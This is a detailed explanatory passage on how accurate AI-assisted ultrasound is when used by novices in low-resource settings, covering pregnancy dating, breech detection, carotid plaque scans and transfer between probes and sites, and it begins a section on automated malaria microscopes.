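The team trained both models only on sonographers' scans. It tested the age model on sonographers' scans of 407 women in North Carolina and on scans of 114 women in Zambia by "novices" with eight hours of training in blind sweeps. The novices were midwives, not community health workers. Many women were scanned with both a standard machine and a handheld Butterfly probe. The table compares the model's average errors, in days, with those of a sonographer's standard measurements of the same women.

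| Who made the sweeps, and with what | Women | Model | Standard measurements | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonographers, standard machine | 406 | 3.8 | 5.2 | −1.8 to −0.9 |
| Sonographers, handheld probe | 104 | 3.3 | 3.8 | −1.3 to 0.1 |
| Midwives, standard machine | 112 | 4.4 | 4.8 | −1.3 to 0.5 |
| Midwives, handheld probe | 56 | 5.0 | 4.7 | −1.0 to 1.7 |

Gomes and colleagues decided in advance to call the model no worse than standard measurements if its average error was less than one day greater. The model met this criterion on scans by sonographers, and on scans by midwives when the analysis combined both kinds of machine. Midwives using the handheld probe are closest to the intended use. For them, the interval for the difference in error extends to 1.7 days, so 56 women are too few to tell whether the model meets the criterion.

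In that last group, the model's estimates of gestational age were also 3.8 days too low on average. Estimates from the sonographers' measurements of the same women were 3.4 days too low, so the reference dates may account for much of the shortfall. In Zambia the reference was each woman's first scan, because women often came for care late and researchers considered the date of the last period less reliable. If the errors followed a normal distribution, about 3% of the women in this group would get an estimate that was wrong by more than two weeks, compared with about 1% for sonographers with standard machines.

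The difference between sonographers and midwives is hard to interpret because the sonographers' test scans came from one country and the midwives' from another. In a regression across all visits, the operator had no clear effect (P = 0.119), and the handheld probe was associated with an extra 0.67 days of error. Using only two of the six sweeps, which take about 20 seconds, increased the midwives' error by 0.1 days. This shorter scan was used for dating pregnancies, not for detecting breech babies.

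On the midwives' sweeps, the second model identified all 21 babies who were not head down, with a specificity of 95%. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could be as low as 84%. On the sonographers' sweeps, it identified 39 of 43. Overall, sensitivity was 94% and specificity 97%. About 11% of babies in this group were not head down, and at that rate four in five of the model's positive results would be right. At term, only 3 to 4% of babies are not head down, so little more than half of its positive results would be right.

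Other stored-scan studies provide less independent support than their number suggests. *Deep learning to estimate gestational age from blind ultrasound sweeps* (Pokaprakarn et al., 2021) describes a parallel model from 4,695 volunteers in North Carolina and Zambia, but both models draw on the same data collection. A meta-analysis, *Use of artificial intelligence for gestational age estimation*, found a pooled error of 2.55 days for blind-sweep video and 4.32 days for single images. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings* points out that only one of the 17 studies in the meta-analysis came from a low- or middle-income country.

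### Running on the phone

"On-device" means that the phone itself does the calculation, so the user needs no connection. Gomes and colleagues timed their two models on Android phones that cost less than $250 refurbished. Phones using their graphics processor returned both results within about a second of the end of a sweep. Phones using their ordinary processor took 1.5 to 2.5 seconds with acceleration software and 10 to 14 seconds without it. The converted model gives the same results on any hardware, so a slower phone only delays them.

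Size is the main obstacle for other models. *Enabling Real-Time Point-of-Care Ultrasound Segmentation* (Weihao Gao, 2026) tested UltraSeg, a model that outlines organs and lesions, on ten public image collections. Its smaller version has 130,000 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 105 million for TransUNet, a leading large model. On a refurbished phone costing about $130, UltraSeg processed 35 frames a second, while TransUNet took about eight seconds per frame. UltraSeg scored 97.7 for outlining fetal heads and TransUNet scored 97.8, where 100 means an exact match with the expert's outline.

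Small size did not make UltraSeg worse on unfamiliar images either. On thyroid nodules, it scored 84 on images from the collection used to train it and 74 on an outside collection. U-Net, a standard model more than 200 times larger, also scored 84 on the first collection but fell to 58 on the second. The equal scores on familiar images therefore did not show which model would do better on unfamiliar ones. For breast lesions, UltraSeg scored slightly higher on the outside images than on those from its training collection, presumably because the outside images were easier, so a change in score between collections can reflect image difficulty as well as domain shift.

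A manufacturer cannot remotely update or monitor a device while it is offline. If engineers discover that a model underestimates ages on a new probe, the correction reaches a phone only when someone connects it. Until then, two workers in the same district could get different answers from the same sweep because their phones have different versions of the model. Auditors also cannot re-read recordings that a phone never uploads. A programme can address both problems by collecting the phones every month or so to copy recordings and install updates, provided that each result includes the version number of the model that produced it.

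### Moving a model to another probe

In *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, Patrick Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026) tested domain shift directly. Their model is also small, but unlike Google's, it outlines the fetal head in a single picture and computes the circumference. They trained it on about 800 images from a Dutch hospital and tested it on another 200, where the average error was 2.3 mm. Then they applied it unchanged to pictures from a $1,350 handheld probe. One sonographer at a clinic in Georgia, USA, took these pictures and scanned the same women with hospital equipment on the same day. Compared with measurements from the hospital equipment for 18 women, the average error was 16.1 mm, about 5% of the average head circumference and nearly seven times the error on the Dutch images.

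The sevenfold increase overstates how much worse the model became, because its Dutch measurements were checked against an expert's annotation of the same picture, while its handheld measurements were checked against another scan on a different machine. The model's error was 10.5 mm, or 4.5 times the Dutch figure, when checked against a manual tracing of the handheld picture itself. For ten women, the sonographer had also measured the head on the handheld's screen. Although the sonographer was experienced, those measurements differed from the hospital's by 14.4 mm on average, compared with 12.7 mm for the model's.

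Gao and colleagues started with 28 usable pairs and dropped ten because the tracing and the hospital record differed by more than 10%. They concluded that these records belonged to other images, which is plausible because every difference was either at most 8% or at least 17%. But the rule would also exclude any woman whose handheld image was badly misleading. If more than a third of the records were mismatched in a study with one sonographer at one clinic, a programme that audits its devices against hospital records should expect mismatches too.

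The error depended heavily on how the software resized the pictures. The handheld produced upright pictures, but the model needed wide ones. When the software stretched each picture to fit, it squashed the head along one axis and the error rose to 49 mm, always an underestimate. Keeping the proportions and filling the empty space with black reduced the error to 16.6 mm. A health worker cannot see this step, and a supervisor who looked at the original picture would find nothing wrong with it.

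Adjusting the model to local conditions proved difficult. Retraining it on two handheld pictures made it worse, raising the share of errors above 40 mm from 5.6% to 10%. With four or more pictures, each doubling of the number reduced the error by about 0.75 mm, but even 27 pictures gave no statistically clear improvement over the unmodified model. The model's outline was smaller than the sonographer's in all ten cases with a measurement on the same picture. Adding a constant to correct for this reduced the disagreement from 8.1 to 3.5 mm but increased the disagreement with the hospital records. A clinic that adjusted its device to match its own sonographer could therefore make the device's measurements agree less with those of the hospital that receives its referrals.

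### Moving a model to another city

The second transfer test had a better result. AuntMinnie's *AI ultrasound model accurately estimates gestational age* describes a study in JAMA Network Open by Angelica Willis of Google Research and colleagues. They adapted a blind-sweep model, trained on the same North Carolina and Zambia collection as the 2022 system, using scans from 120 women in Chicago, half for training and half for validation. They then tested it on 192 other women in Chicago and 193 in Nairobi, all 16 to 36 weeks pregnant.

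Two people made the sweeps in Chicago and three in Nairobi, none with previous ultrasound experience. The model transferred from Chicago to Nairobi with almost no loss of accuracy, with an average error of 4.1 days in Chicago and 4.3 in Nairobi. Across both cities the average error was 4.2 days, compared with 4.5 for standard clinical assessment, which was well within the researchers' one-day margin.

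Several things could explain why this model transferred and the head-circumference model didn't. Its original training collection included scans from a handheld probe, and the adaptation in Chicago used data from 60 women, not two or 27 pictures. It also pools many clips from each visit, so one misleading frame affects the result less. The two studies differ in all these respects and in their reference standards, so they can't show which difference matters. The Nairobi result is good evidence about that city and those three operators, but weaker evidence about a model trained elsewhere or a district that uses another probe.

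Transfer also depends on the task. *Diagnostic Performance of Universal-Learning Ultrasound AI Across Multiple Organs and Tasks* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition that tested 15 algorithms on 2,479 images, some from a Dutch hospital that had supplied no training data. The winner outlined fetal heads well, with an overlap of 94%. When it classified breast cancers by molecular subtype, its score fell from 0.571 on images from familiar hospitals to 0.508 on the Dutch ones (guessing scores 0.5). The researchers present this as a failure to generalise, but the algorithm was little better than guessing even on images from familiar hospitals. The results warn more clearly that a single model can be excellent at outlining a skull but almost useless at a harder judgement, and that a device may show both answers on the same screen.

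### Quality checks and confident errors

An image-quality check needs a score and a cut-off. The Google system's score is the inverse of the variance, which the model already calculates for every second of video. Gomes and colleagues found that clips with high scores had small errors and tended to show the head or abdomen, while in low-scoring examples the fetus was not visible. They suggest that an app could prompt the user to repeat a poor sweep. The accuracy figures above come from using the score to weight clips, so they do not show whether midwives would respond to the prompt or make a better sweep the second time.

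Choosing the cut-off involves the same trade-off as choosing a threshold for referral. In the study by Willis and colleagues, the software rejected 7.9% of sweeps in Chicago and 1.8% in Nairobi. If rejections were independent, a visit with six sweeps would include at least one rejection 39% of the time at the Chicago rate and 10% at the Nairobi rate. The Chicago operators had a handout, spoken instructions and a brief demonstration, while the Nairobi operators had six hours of hands-on training. Better training is the obvious explanation for the lower rate in Nairobi, but with only five operators in two cities, differences between individual operators could also explain it.

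Repeating a sweep takes ten seconds, so a fairly strict check on scan quality is reasonable if the second attempt usually works. For some women it won't, because their scans are hard to read even when the user moves the probe well. A programme needs a rule for these women, such as referral to a sonographer after three failed attempts. Otherwise, the user may keep trying until the software accepts a scan. Accuracy figures that exclude rejected scans also leave these women out. Checks can also be too weak, as with a cervix camera in routine use that had no effective check and gave results from unusable pictures.

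Quality scores are least reliable when the input differs from anything in the training data. Training fits the variance to the model's errors on the training clips, but nothing in the formula controls the variance on other inputs. The model still returns an age and a variance for an unfamiliar clip, and the variance can be small. The 2022 collection contained very few videos from before 12 weeks or after 37, and Gomes and colleagues say that they cannot vouch for the model in those ranges. A range check helps only if it relies on something other than the model's own estimate, because software that misjudges a 12-week pregnancy as 17 weeks will classify the woman as within range.

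The output format can force an error too. The breech model returns one probability per woman, on a scale from "head down" to "not head down". Christine Watima's patient in Kenya was carrying twins, one of them breech, and no value on that scale describes her pregnancy. Sweeping in the wrong direction could also cause an error. The software has no position sensor, so the order in which the head and body appear is presumably an important clue to how the baby is lying. A user who swept downwards instead of upwards could make a head-down baby look breech, even in a sharp video. *Automated Quality Assessment of Blind Sweep Obstetric Ultrasound for Improved Diagnosis* (2026) starts from the premise that minimally trained users are likely to depart from the intended protocol in ways like this.

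Checking whether several models disagree is a common way to detect unfamiliar inputs, but models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Gao and colleagues trained their head-circumference model five times from different random starting points. On the handheld pictures, the five versions' average errors were all close to 16 mm, with a standard deviation of 0.6 mm, so a clinic comparing their track records would have found them equally trustworthy.

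### What the recordings leave out

The people who made the sweeps in these tests knew that researchers would examine their work. Five operators made all the test sweeps in Chicago and Nairobi, and every handheld picture in Georgia came from a trained sonographer who had found the correct view. Gates Foundation slides on blind sweeps distinguish the intended paths from the actual ones. A research collection can't show how a worker like Zainab Husla in Sierra Leone sweeps on a busy afternoon months after training.

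Some developers have moved from stored scans to live use. UNC School of Medicine lists a 2024 study in which novices used a probe with built-in AI. According to *Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system*, developers trained the ScanNav FetalCheck software on more than two million stored images from Australia, India and the UK, and had validated it only on stored data before the planned test in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa.

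The Chicago and Nairobi test included 385 women, too few to represent rare conditions. A condition that affects one pregnancy in 1,000 has a 68% chance of not appearing at all in a group that size. If it does appear, it will probably be in one woman, whose result has almost no effect on the average. Gomes and colleagues could also include only women with a reliable reference for gestational age and fetal position, which a woman who comes in only once, late in pregnancy and already bleeding, is unlikely to have. The model may work well for such women, but the published error of about four days was measured in others.

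Tests on stored scans also leave out what happens after the result. A breech result can count as correct without anyone telling the woman, finding the fare or persuading the hospital to admit her. The software found 39 breech and sideways babies on recordings by sonographers in North Carolina and Zambia, and each counts as a success whether or not the finding would have changed the delivery.

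## Ultrasound accuracy with minimally trained users

In *Diagnostic Accuracy of an Integrated AI Tool to Estimate Gestational Age*, Stringer, Pokaprakarn and colleagues (2024) tested how accurate a finished device was when newly trained people used it. These users scanned 400 pregnant women in Lusaka, Zambia, and Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and the researchers compared the results with a more accurate test. The device consisted of a Butterfly iQ+ handheld probe and an Android tablet. The tablet ran the model that Pokaprakarn's team had developed in parallel with Google's, and it needed no internet connection.

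### Four hundred women in two cities

Every woman joined before 14 weeks, when a sonographer used a vaginal probe to measure the fetus from crown to rump. Fetuses differ little in size at that stage, so the measurement dates the pregnancy reliably, and it served as the reference standard. A random schedule then assigned each woman return visits in three stages of pregnancy. At each visit a novice scanned her, and then a qualified sonographer measured the fetus with a high-end machine. Neither knew the reference date or the other's result.

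The paper describes the novices as clinicians with no formal training in sonography, so its results are not direct evidence about community health workers. They had one day of training, half of it spent scanning patients under an experienced sonographer's supervision. Before each scan, they measured the height of the womb above the pubic bone and entered it into the software, which used it to adjust the probe and set the number of sweeps to request. Feeling for the top of the womb is routine for a midwife, but a community health worker may have to learn it.

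The tablet showed no live image, and users had to repeat any sweep that fell below a quality threshold. The version in the study didn't display the estimated gestational age, so novices couldn't repeat a scan just because the estimate looked odd, but this also meant nobody had to explain a result to a woman or decide how to act on it.

| Weeks of pregnancy | Women | Average error in days: novice with AI / sonographer | Within 7 days | Within 14 days |
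|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 27 | 399 | 3.2 / 3.0 | 90.7% / 92.5% | 99.8% / 99.8% |
| 28 to 36 | 359 | 6.1 / 7.1 | 64.4% / 57.1% | 91.4% / 87.2% |
| 37 to 40 | 175 | 11.5 / 9.1 | 28.0% / 46.3% | 66.3% / 74.3% |

Stringer and colleagues decided in advance to call the AI and the sonographers equivalent if the 95% confidence interval for the difference in their average error stayed within two days either way. In the main test, at 14 to 27 weeks, the interval met that standard, running from 0.14 days in the AI's favour to 0.45 days in the sonographers' favour. The AI gave no estimate for one woman in 400.

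Many clinics have no sonographer, and their staff date a pregnancy from the last period or the height of the womb. In the same women at the same stage, those methods were wrong by an average of 7.4 and 7.1 days, more than twice the AI's error. In addition, 23 women couldn't remember when their last period was. It is much clearer that the AI is more accurate than these methods than that it matches an expert.

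At 28 to 36 weeks, the novices did slightly better than the sonographers, but about one woman in 12 still got an estimate that was off by more than two weeks. Doctors need to know the gestational age in these weeks to decide whether a woman in preterm labour should have steroids to protect the baby. An estimate recorded from a scan at 20 weeks is a better guide than a new scan at 32. Stringer and colleagues cite Zambian records in which 85% of first antenatal visits were by 27 weeks and 97% by 36 weeks, so roughly one woman in eight would have her first scan during the less accurate period.

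After 37 weeks, a third of the AI's estimates were wrong by more than two weeks. The paper calls the comparison with sonographers inconclusive because the interval for the difference, 1.2 to 3.7 days, spans the two-day margin. But the whole interval is above zero, so the AI was less accurate, though by how much is uncertain. The researchers advise against using the tool to date a pregnancy at term, which is hard to follow when a woman arrives at 38 weeks without knowing how far along she is.

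Among the 97 women with a body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height) of 30 or more, the AI's average error was 0.7 days greater than the sonographers', with an interval from 0.07 to 1.33. It was 0.5 days greater in North Carolina and 0.2 days smaller in Zambia. According to the announcement from the UNC Institute for Global Health and Infectious Diseases, the technology performed well in women with high BMI, which is fair if judged by the two-day margin. The paper didn't adjust these subgroup figures for the number of comparisons, so they only weakly suggest that the AI is slightly less accurate for heavier women. The study excluded women with a BMI of 40 or more, for whom the difference could be larger.

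### The women outside the study

The study also excluded women with twins, women whose fetus had a known major anomaly, and anyone under 18. Of 951 women who appeared eligible from their records, 480 were not enrolled because the team couldn't reach them, they proved ineligible, or they weren't interested. The participants had a median of 13 years of education.

Another difference from village use is that a sonographer had already confirmed that each woman had a single living fetus in the womb before a novice scanned her. In a village, the device may provide the first and only scan of the pregnancy, and some of the women will have the problems that the sonographers in Lusaka and Chapel Hill had ruled out.

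In the accompanying editorial, Gimovsky and colleagues called the method a major step forward but "far from a silver bullet", according to Healio's *AI-enhanced, portable ultrasound tool reliably measures gestational age* (2024). They argued that ultrasound improves care only where there are also trained staff, basic medicines and equipment, and a referral system for the complications it reveals. They were also wary of extending AI to fetal anatomy surveys and blood flow measurements, because the fetus moves unpredictably and its anatomy changes over time.

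Since then, the study in Chicago and Nairobi has found similar accuracy with a related model and five more novices. Eisenkolb, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Real‐time gestational‐age estimation at 11–13 weeks using artificial intelligence*, tested automated dating earlier in pregnancy, but experienced sonographers did the scans as part of routine care, so the results are evidence about the software and not about novices' use of it. Stringer and several colleagues also co-wrote the Zambian evaluation protocol, *A pilot study to implement artificial intelligence-enabled, point-of-care obstetric ultrasound*, which shifts the focus from accuracy to introducing the tool in ordinary clinics.

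### Seven doctors in Shanghai

In pregnancy dating, the software does all the interpretation. A study in Shanghai left more of it to the users, seven general practitioners (Annals of Family Medicine, 2026, press release). They checked the carotid arteries of the neck for plaque, fatty deposits that raise the risk of stroke. After classroom teaching and hands-on practice, they scanned 169 high-risk patients at four community health centres while software marked suspected plaque on the screen. Two senior ultrasound specialists later reviewed all the recordings to decide who had plaque.

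The doctors detected plaque in about 87% of the patients who had it and correctly ruled it out in about 91% of those who did not. These figures combine the results of all seven doctors, whose performance varied.

Such an average can hide one doctor's poor results. In a hypothetical case, each of the seven doctors examines 12 patients with plaque. Six doctors find 11 cases each, and the seventh finds seven. Together they find 73 of 84, or 87%, but a patient with plaque who sees the seventh doctor has only a 58% chance of a correct result. A programme that looked only at the total would have no reason to retrain that doctor.

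Chance can also make a competent doctor look poor. If all seven doctors had a true sensitivity of 87%, at least one would still detect seven or fewer of 12 cases in about 9% of such studies. The Shanghai doctors scanned an average of about 24 patients each, including those without plaque, so even a full set of individual results would be weak evidence about any one doctor. To assess individual users, a programme would have to record each user's results separately over many months and check a sample of the patients each user cleared.

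The misses were also concentrated at the fork where the carotid artery divides. The release puts the misses there at 22 of 118, or 18.6%, "among vessels with confirmed plaque". If 118 is the number of all vessels with confirmed plaque, some of the concentration may reflect how often plaque forms at the fork. If it is the number with plaque at the fork, the doctors missed nearly one in five there. Either way, per-patient sensitivity can hide these misses, because a patient with plaque in two places counts as correctly identified even when the doctor finds only one.

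The researchers suggest that the software may be weaker at the fork or that the doctors may not have made good use of its marks. Saving the software's marks alongside each doctor's finding would show whether the model needs improving or the doctors need better teaching. Pregnancy scans are likely to have similar weak spots. A user whose sweeps always start too high could still date pregnancies accurately from the baby's head and abdomen, but would never record the lower edge of the womb, where a low placenta lies.

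Each scan took about eight minutes, which the researchers admit is hard to fit into an ordinary appointment. They suggest stroke clinics, outreach campaigns and home care as better places to start.

### A remote specialist in Guatemala

Another design uses AI to save specialists time but leaves the diagnosis to them. *Development and Evaluation of an AI-Driven Telemedicine System for Prenatal Healthcare* (Barrientos, Pérez and colleagues, 2025) describes NatalIA, a system for midwives in rural Guatemala. The midwife makes blind sweeps and uploads the video. The software picks out frames that show standard views of the head, abdomen, heart, spine or thigh bone, and a remote specialist interprets them and emails the midwife. The specialist can also download the whole video.

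Eight midwives tested the system. They had five to 15 years' experience of prenatal care but none with ultrasound. After an hour's training, each made two blind sweeps of a phantom, a plastic model of a 23-week pregnancy. They found the website easy to use and reported little mental strain, though several mentioned unreliable electricity or internet at home. Participants also asked for versions in Mayan languages. The test involved no pregnant women, and the phantom lay still and always contained the same single, normal fetus.

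The researchers trained the software on 90 videos that nursing students made of a phantom. Its best version classified 93% of frames correctly, but that figure may be too high. The team added nearly identical neighbouring frames before dividing the frames into training and validation sets, so near-copies could have ended up in both.

The results were less favourable for the midwives' scans. Specialists counted the standard views in the same recordings, and their totals for all eight midwives differed widely from the software's.

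| View | Software | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 77 | 40 |
| Thigh bone | 56 | 37 |
| Abdomen | 36 | 20 |
| Spine | 16 | 23 |
| Heart | 18 | 38 |

Barrientos and colleagues write that most of the software's predictions matched the specialists' evaluations. The counts alone can't confirm this, because even equal totals could refer to different frames. They do show that the software missed at least 20 heart views. It found none in two midwives' recordings, while the specialists found six in one set and three in the other.

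If the software selects extra pictures of the head, it wastes a little of the specialist's time. Leaving pictures out is more serious, because a specialist who sees no view of the heart may conclude that the midwife failed to capture one. A busy specialist has little reason to check the full video, since the system is meant to make that unnecessary. The specialist could still recognise twins or a malformation, which a device that only dates the pregnancy cannot do. To keep that advantage, the programme could have specialists watch a random sample of full videos and count what the software left out.

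A test with a phantom also can't measure how long a woman would wait for the specialist's answer or whether the midwife would find her again.

### Studies in progress

*Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system*, the protocol for Ghana, Kenya and South Africa, appeared in September 2026 without results. Researchers plan to recruit 969 women at 13 facilities, from large referral hospitals to midwife-run units in Cape Town. Each woman has one visit at 11 to 13 weeks and another on a randomly chosen date between 14 and 27 weeks. At both visits a sonographer scans her, and then a midwife makes six sweeps with the same type of handheld probe, so probe quality can't explain a difference between the results. The study is open to women carrying twins but excludes those whose fetus has a known major abnormality.

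The midwives see the gestational age on the screen. The study is part of a larger project on pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure in pregnancy. WHO recommends that women at higher risk start aspirin, ideally before 20 weeks, and one planned analysis will measure how well the device identifies women who are still under 20 weeks. This is more useful than an average error, because a four-day error is harmless at 15 weeks but can change the decision about aspirin at 19 weeks and five days.

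The protocol includes careful audits of the sonographers. They were already qualified but still had to submit 20 scans for expert scoring before the study began, and experts continue to score samples of their images and exclude those that fail. The protocol describes no similar test for the midwives or scoring of their sweeps, although a secure server stores the videos. Scoring these would show whether the worst estimates came from the worst sweeps. Excluding poor reference images could also make the AI look more accurate than it is, since some will come from women who are hard to scan, and the AI may do worst in the same women.

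*AI-powered Task-shifting for High Quality Fetal Ultrasound Service in Community Healthcare Settings* (Koirala, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) presents a project for community health nurses in Nepal. The team is collecting about 9,100 scans of nine sweeps each, mostly from two large hospitals. The software is meant to detect a heartbeat, twins, a pregnancy outside the womb and the position of the placenta. The team will test it on 500 women and compare nurses using AI with radiologists and with nurses who already perform rural scans in the usual way. The last comparison is especially valuable because most studies compare a novice and an AI only with an expert.

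The nurses have not yet tested the device, and the early results for the software are modest. On 45 test scans, the best versions correctly distinguished head-down babies from others 76% of the time. About 79% of the babies in the project's labelled scans were head down, so a program that always answered "head down" would probably do as well. Koirala and colleagues say the best existing systems are about 95% accurate. Their software was 96% accurate at telling whether the placenta was on the front or back wall of the womb, but that difference is not what puts a woman in danger.

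### How much training, and in what

| Study | Users | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Zambia, 2022 | Midwives | 8 hours on blind sweeps |
| Lusaka and Chapel Hill | Clinicians new to ultrasound | 1 day on software, positioning, probe handling and sweeps |
| Chicago | 2 operators new to ultrasound | Handout, spoken instructions and a brief demonstration |
| Nairobi | 3 operators new to ultrasound | 6 hours of hands-on practice |
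| Ghana, Kenya and South Africa | Midwives | 1 day, with an hour's lecture and practice on pregnant women |
| Guatemala | Midwives | 1 hour on sweeps and a short introduction to the website |
| Shanghai | General practitioners | Classroom and hands-on course in finding plaque |

The pregnancy courses mainly taught people to record a scan. They deliberately left out interpretation because the software or a remote specialist does it. But the course descriptions don't mention referral either, including what to tell a woman about a worrying result, where to send her, and when to send her despite a normal result. A programme that copied a one-day course from an accuracy study would have to add this training.

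None of the descriptions mentions retesting users' skill weeks or months later. Stringer and colleagues probably have relevant data, because their novices scanned women for at least ten months, but the paper compares results by stage of pregnancy, country and BMI, not by time since training. Even a comparison by time since training would cover only people who used the probe regularly in a study where an outside auditor visited every quarter. A worker who scans two women a month has far less chance to keep up her technique.

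The table cannot show how much training is right, because the studies used different software and tested different people. In the study that AuntMinnie describes, the software rejected fewer sweeps in Nairobi than in Chicago. If longer training explains this, its main benefit was fewer repeат sweeps. Average errors hardly differed between the two sites, presumably because the quality check excluded poorer sweeps from the accuracy figures. *Automated Quality Assessment of Blind Sweep Obstetric Ultrasound for Improved Diagnosis* treats the effect of poor sweeps on these models as an open question.

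*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings* summarises a pilot with more users, run by Sesay and colleagues in Tonkolili District, Sierra Leone, where 81 health workers at seven facilities made 2,315 scans with a phone-based device. About 84% of the scans were good enough for AI or a remote reader. Tutorial videos and the worker's skill level predicted scan quality. In the study by Stringer and colleagues, only one scan in 400 gave no result at 14 to 27 weeks, but the software required users to repeat each sweep until it passed, so that rate is not directly comparable with the 84%.

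Reviews can also be unreliable about who performed the scans. According to the text of the same review, minimally trained health workers did the scanning in an influential Ethiopian study by van den Heuvel and colleagues, but according to the review's table, an experienced sonographer did.

### What a date leaves out

A device can date a pregnancy to within three days and still miss placenta praevia, in which the placenta lies over the cervix. In the Nepali project, 14 of about 1,620 labelled pregnancies were twins, and two of about 1,400 had placenta praevia. At those rates, 1,000 women offered dating scans would include eight or nine with twins and one or two with placenta praevia. The planned field test of 500 would include about four twin pregnancies and quite possibly no cases of placenta praevia, too few to show whether the nurses and their software can detect either.

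The sweeps often record more than gestational age. Healio describes an earlier study by Toscano and colleagues in which operators without formal training made blind sweeps with a portable device. The method detected all the multiple pregnancies and 92% of the babies who were not head down. Slides from the Gates Foundation list programs for seven tasks, including detecting multiple pregnancy, measuring amniotic fluid and locating the placenta, but none for fetal anomalies. Stringer told Healio that his team was working on several of these programs. Adding them would help detect twins sooner than malformations, and each new alarm would also cause some needless referrals.

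Recker (2026), in *Point-of-care ultrasound in obstetrics and gynecology*, describes what a quick bedside scan should and shouldn't be used for. It can show whether there is a heartbeat, how the baby is lying and whether the placenta is clearly away from the cervix. It can't replace a full examination of the baby's anatomy, and a suspected low placenta needs a vaginal scan, an expert or both. Christine Watima, the Kenyan nurse, was checking for twins on a live image when she also found that one was breech. The novices in Lusaka and Chapel Hill saw no image, so they couldn't have noticed anything unexpected on the scan.

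Software that learns to date pregnancies from scans of healthy fetuses will probably rely heavily on size, so it will tend to underestimate the age of a fetus that has grown poorly. Suppose a woman has her first scan at 32 weeks and the software estimates 29. Her baby appears to be a normal size for its age, which hides the poor growth, and she gets a due date three weeks too late. A sonographer who measured the baby only once could make the same mistake. Recker explains that diagnosing poor growth takes repeated measurements and an assessment of blood flow.

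None of these studies measured whether a reassuring estimate from the device replaces a fuller examination. Where no sonographer is within reach, there is no fuller examination to replace, and an accurate date is clearly better than a guess from the last period. The risk is greater where a full scan is available but expensive or far away. A woman who gets a due date from the device can reasonably believe that she has had her scan, and a clinic could record it as the ultrasound that WHO recommends before 24 weeks. Recker warns against treating dating scans and full scans as equivalent. A programme could record them separately in its register and check whether full scans decline after it introduces the devices.

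The worker can also tell each woman that the scan did not check for twins, a low placenta or malformations. The womb measurement that Stringer's novices entered before each scan is another safeguard. A womb much larger than the estimated gestational age suggests could mean twins, and a clear mismatch in either direction could be a reason to refer the woman for a full scan. Workers would have to ignore small mismatches, because dating by womb height was wrong by a week on average.

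## Field accuracy of automated microscopes and rapid-test readers for malaria

Community health workers who test for malaria mostly use rapid tests, not microscopes. A rapid test is a strip in a plastic case that shows a line if a drop of blood contains certain proteins from the malaria parasite. Automated microscopes matter to a village worker mainly when the clinic she refers patients to uses one.

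### From finger prick to parasite count

In ordinary microscopy, a technician pricks the patient's finger and puts two drops of blood on a glass slide. She leaves one as a thick film, many cells deep, and smears the other into a thin film, one cell deep. The thick film lets her search more blood, while the thin film makes it easier to tell which species of parasite is present. She stains both with Giemsa, a dye that colours the parasites, and searches 100 or more fields of view at high magnification. If she finds parasites, she counts them against the blood cells to estimate how many there are in a microlitre (µL), which is one cubic millimetre of blood. For a thin film the formula is:

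parasites per µL = (infected red cells / all red cells counted) × 5,000,000

The last number is the usual assumption about how many red cells a microlitre contains.

A person must smear and stain the blood, add oil and a cover slip, and insert the slide before the EasyScan GO scanner can examine it (Das, Vongpromek and colleagues, 2022, *Field evaluation of the diagnostic performance of EasyScan GO*). The machine then photographs 144 fields of the thick film. Its software picks out possible parasites, quickly discards most of them, and passes the rest to a neural network that classifies each one as a parasite or not. The result is positive if the number of suspected parasites per white blood cell exceeds a fixed threshold. This takes 20 to 30 minutes.

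miLab, from the South Korean company Noul, also does the smearing and staining. The user puts 5 µL of blood on a cartridge, and the machine spreads it into a thin film, presses patches of dye-soaked gel onto it and scans about 200,000 red cells. According to Addae, Awortwe-Quaicoe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the diagnostic performance of miLab™ for detection of malaria parasites*, the user's part takes less than two minutes and the result arrives in 15 to 25. The machine weighs about 11 kg, so it is portable but sits on a bench.

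### Poor slides and the EasyScan GO

Das and colleagues tested the EasyScan GO in 2018 and 2019 at 11 sites in 11 countries, on 2,250 slides that expert microscopists also read. Compared with the experts, the machine had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 76%. It found 57% of infections with fewer than 200 parasites per µL and 90% of those with 200 to 2,000. Another 98 slides gave no valid result.

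Poor slides led to many more false alarms. Specificity was 85% at sites with mostly good slides and 52% at the others. Stain deposits and dirt can look like parasites, and the software allows for only a certain number of such objects before it calls a slide positive, so a dirty slide can test positive whether or not the patient has malaria. Sensitivity was higher at the sites with poorer slides (94% against 89%) because dirt gave some infected patients a positive result. If 10% of patients had malaria, about 40% of positive results would be correct at the sites with better slides and 18% at the others.

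Slide quality affected the other measures too. The machine's parasite count was within 25% of the experts' count on 27% of slides at the sites with better slides and 17% at the others. But the software recognised *Plasmodium vivax* more reliably at the sites with poorer slides. Das and colleagues suspect that some of the dirt resembled late-stage parasites, which the software treats as a sign of *vivax*.

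The experts read the poor slides accurately, so a laboratory could have a slide-preparation problem for years and discover it only after buying a scanner. These sites were research groups with a shared manual and outside quality control, yet about 30% of the slides came from the sites with poorer slides. Ordinary clinics would probably do worse. The software can flag slides that look poor, but this helps only if someone has time to prepare new ones.

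An automated microscope tested on returning travellers at a London hospital also produced many false positives. It detected 99 of 113 infections, according to UCLH, the hospital trust. Robohub's *High tech microscope with ML software for detecting malaria in returning travellers* reports that it also flagged 122 uninfected samples, so more than half of its positive results were wrong.

### miLab in Kumasi

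Addae and colleagues tested miLab on blood from 300 patients with suspected malaria at three health facilities in and around Kumasi, Ghana. Their reference standard was nested PCR, which copies parasite DNA in two rounds so that it can be detected. It detected malaria in 104 patients, all infected with *Plasmodium falciparum*, the species that causes most malaria deaths. Two trained technicians also read slides from every patient without seeing each other's results, and an expert settled their disagreements.

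| Reader | Infections found, of 104 | False alarms, of 196 |
|---|---|---|
| miLab | 98 (94.2%) | 2 |
| First technician alone | 91 (87.5%) | 0 |
| Second technician alone | 62 (59.6%) | 6 |
| Both technicians, with the expert | 89 (85.6%) | 4 |

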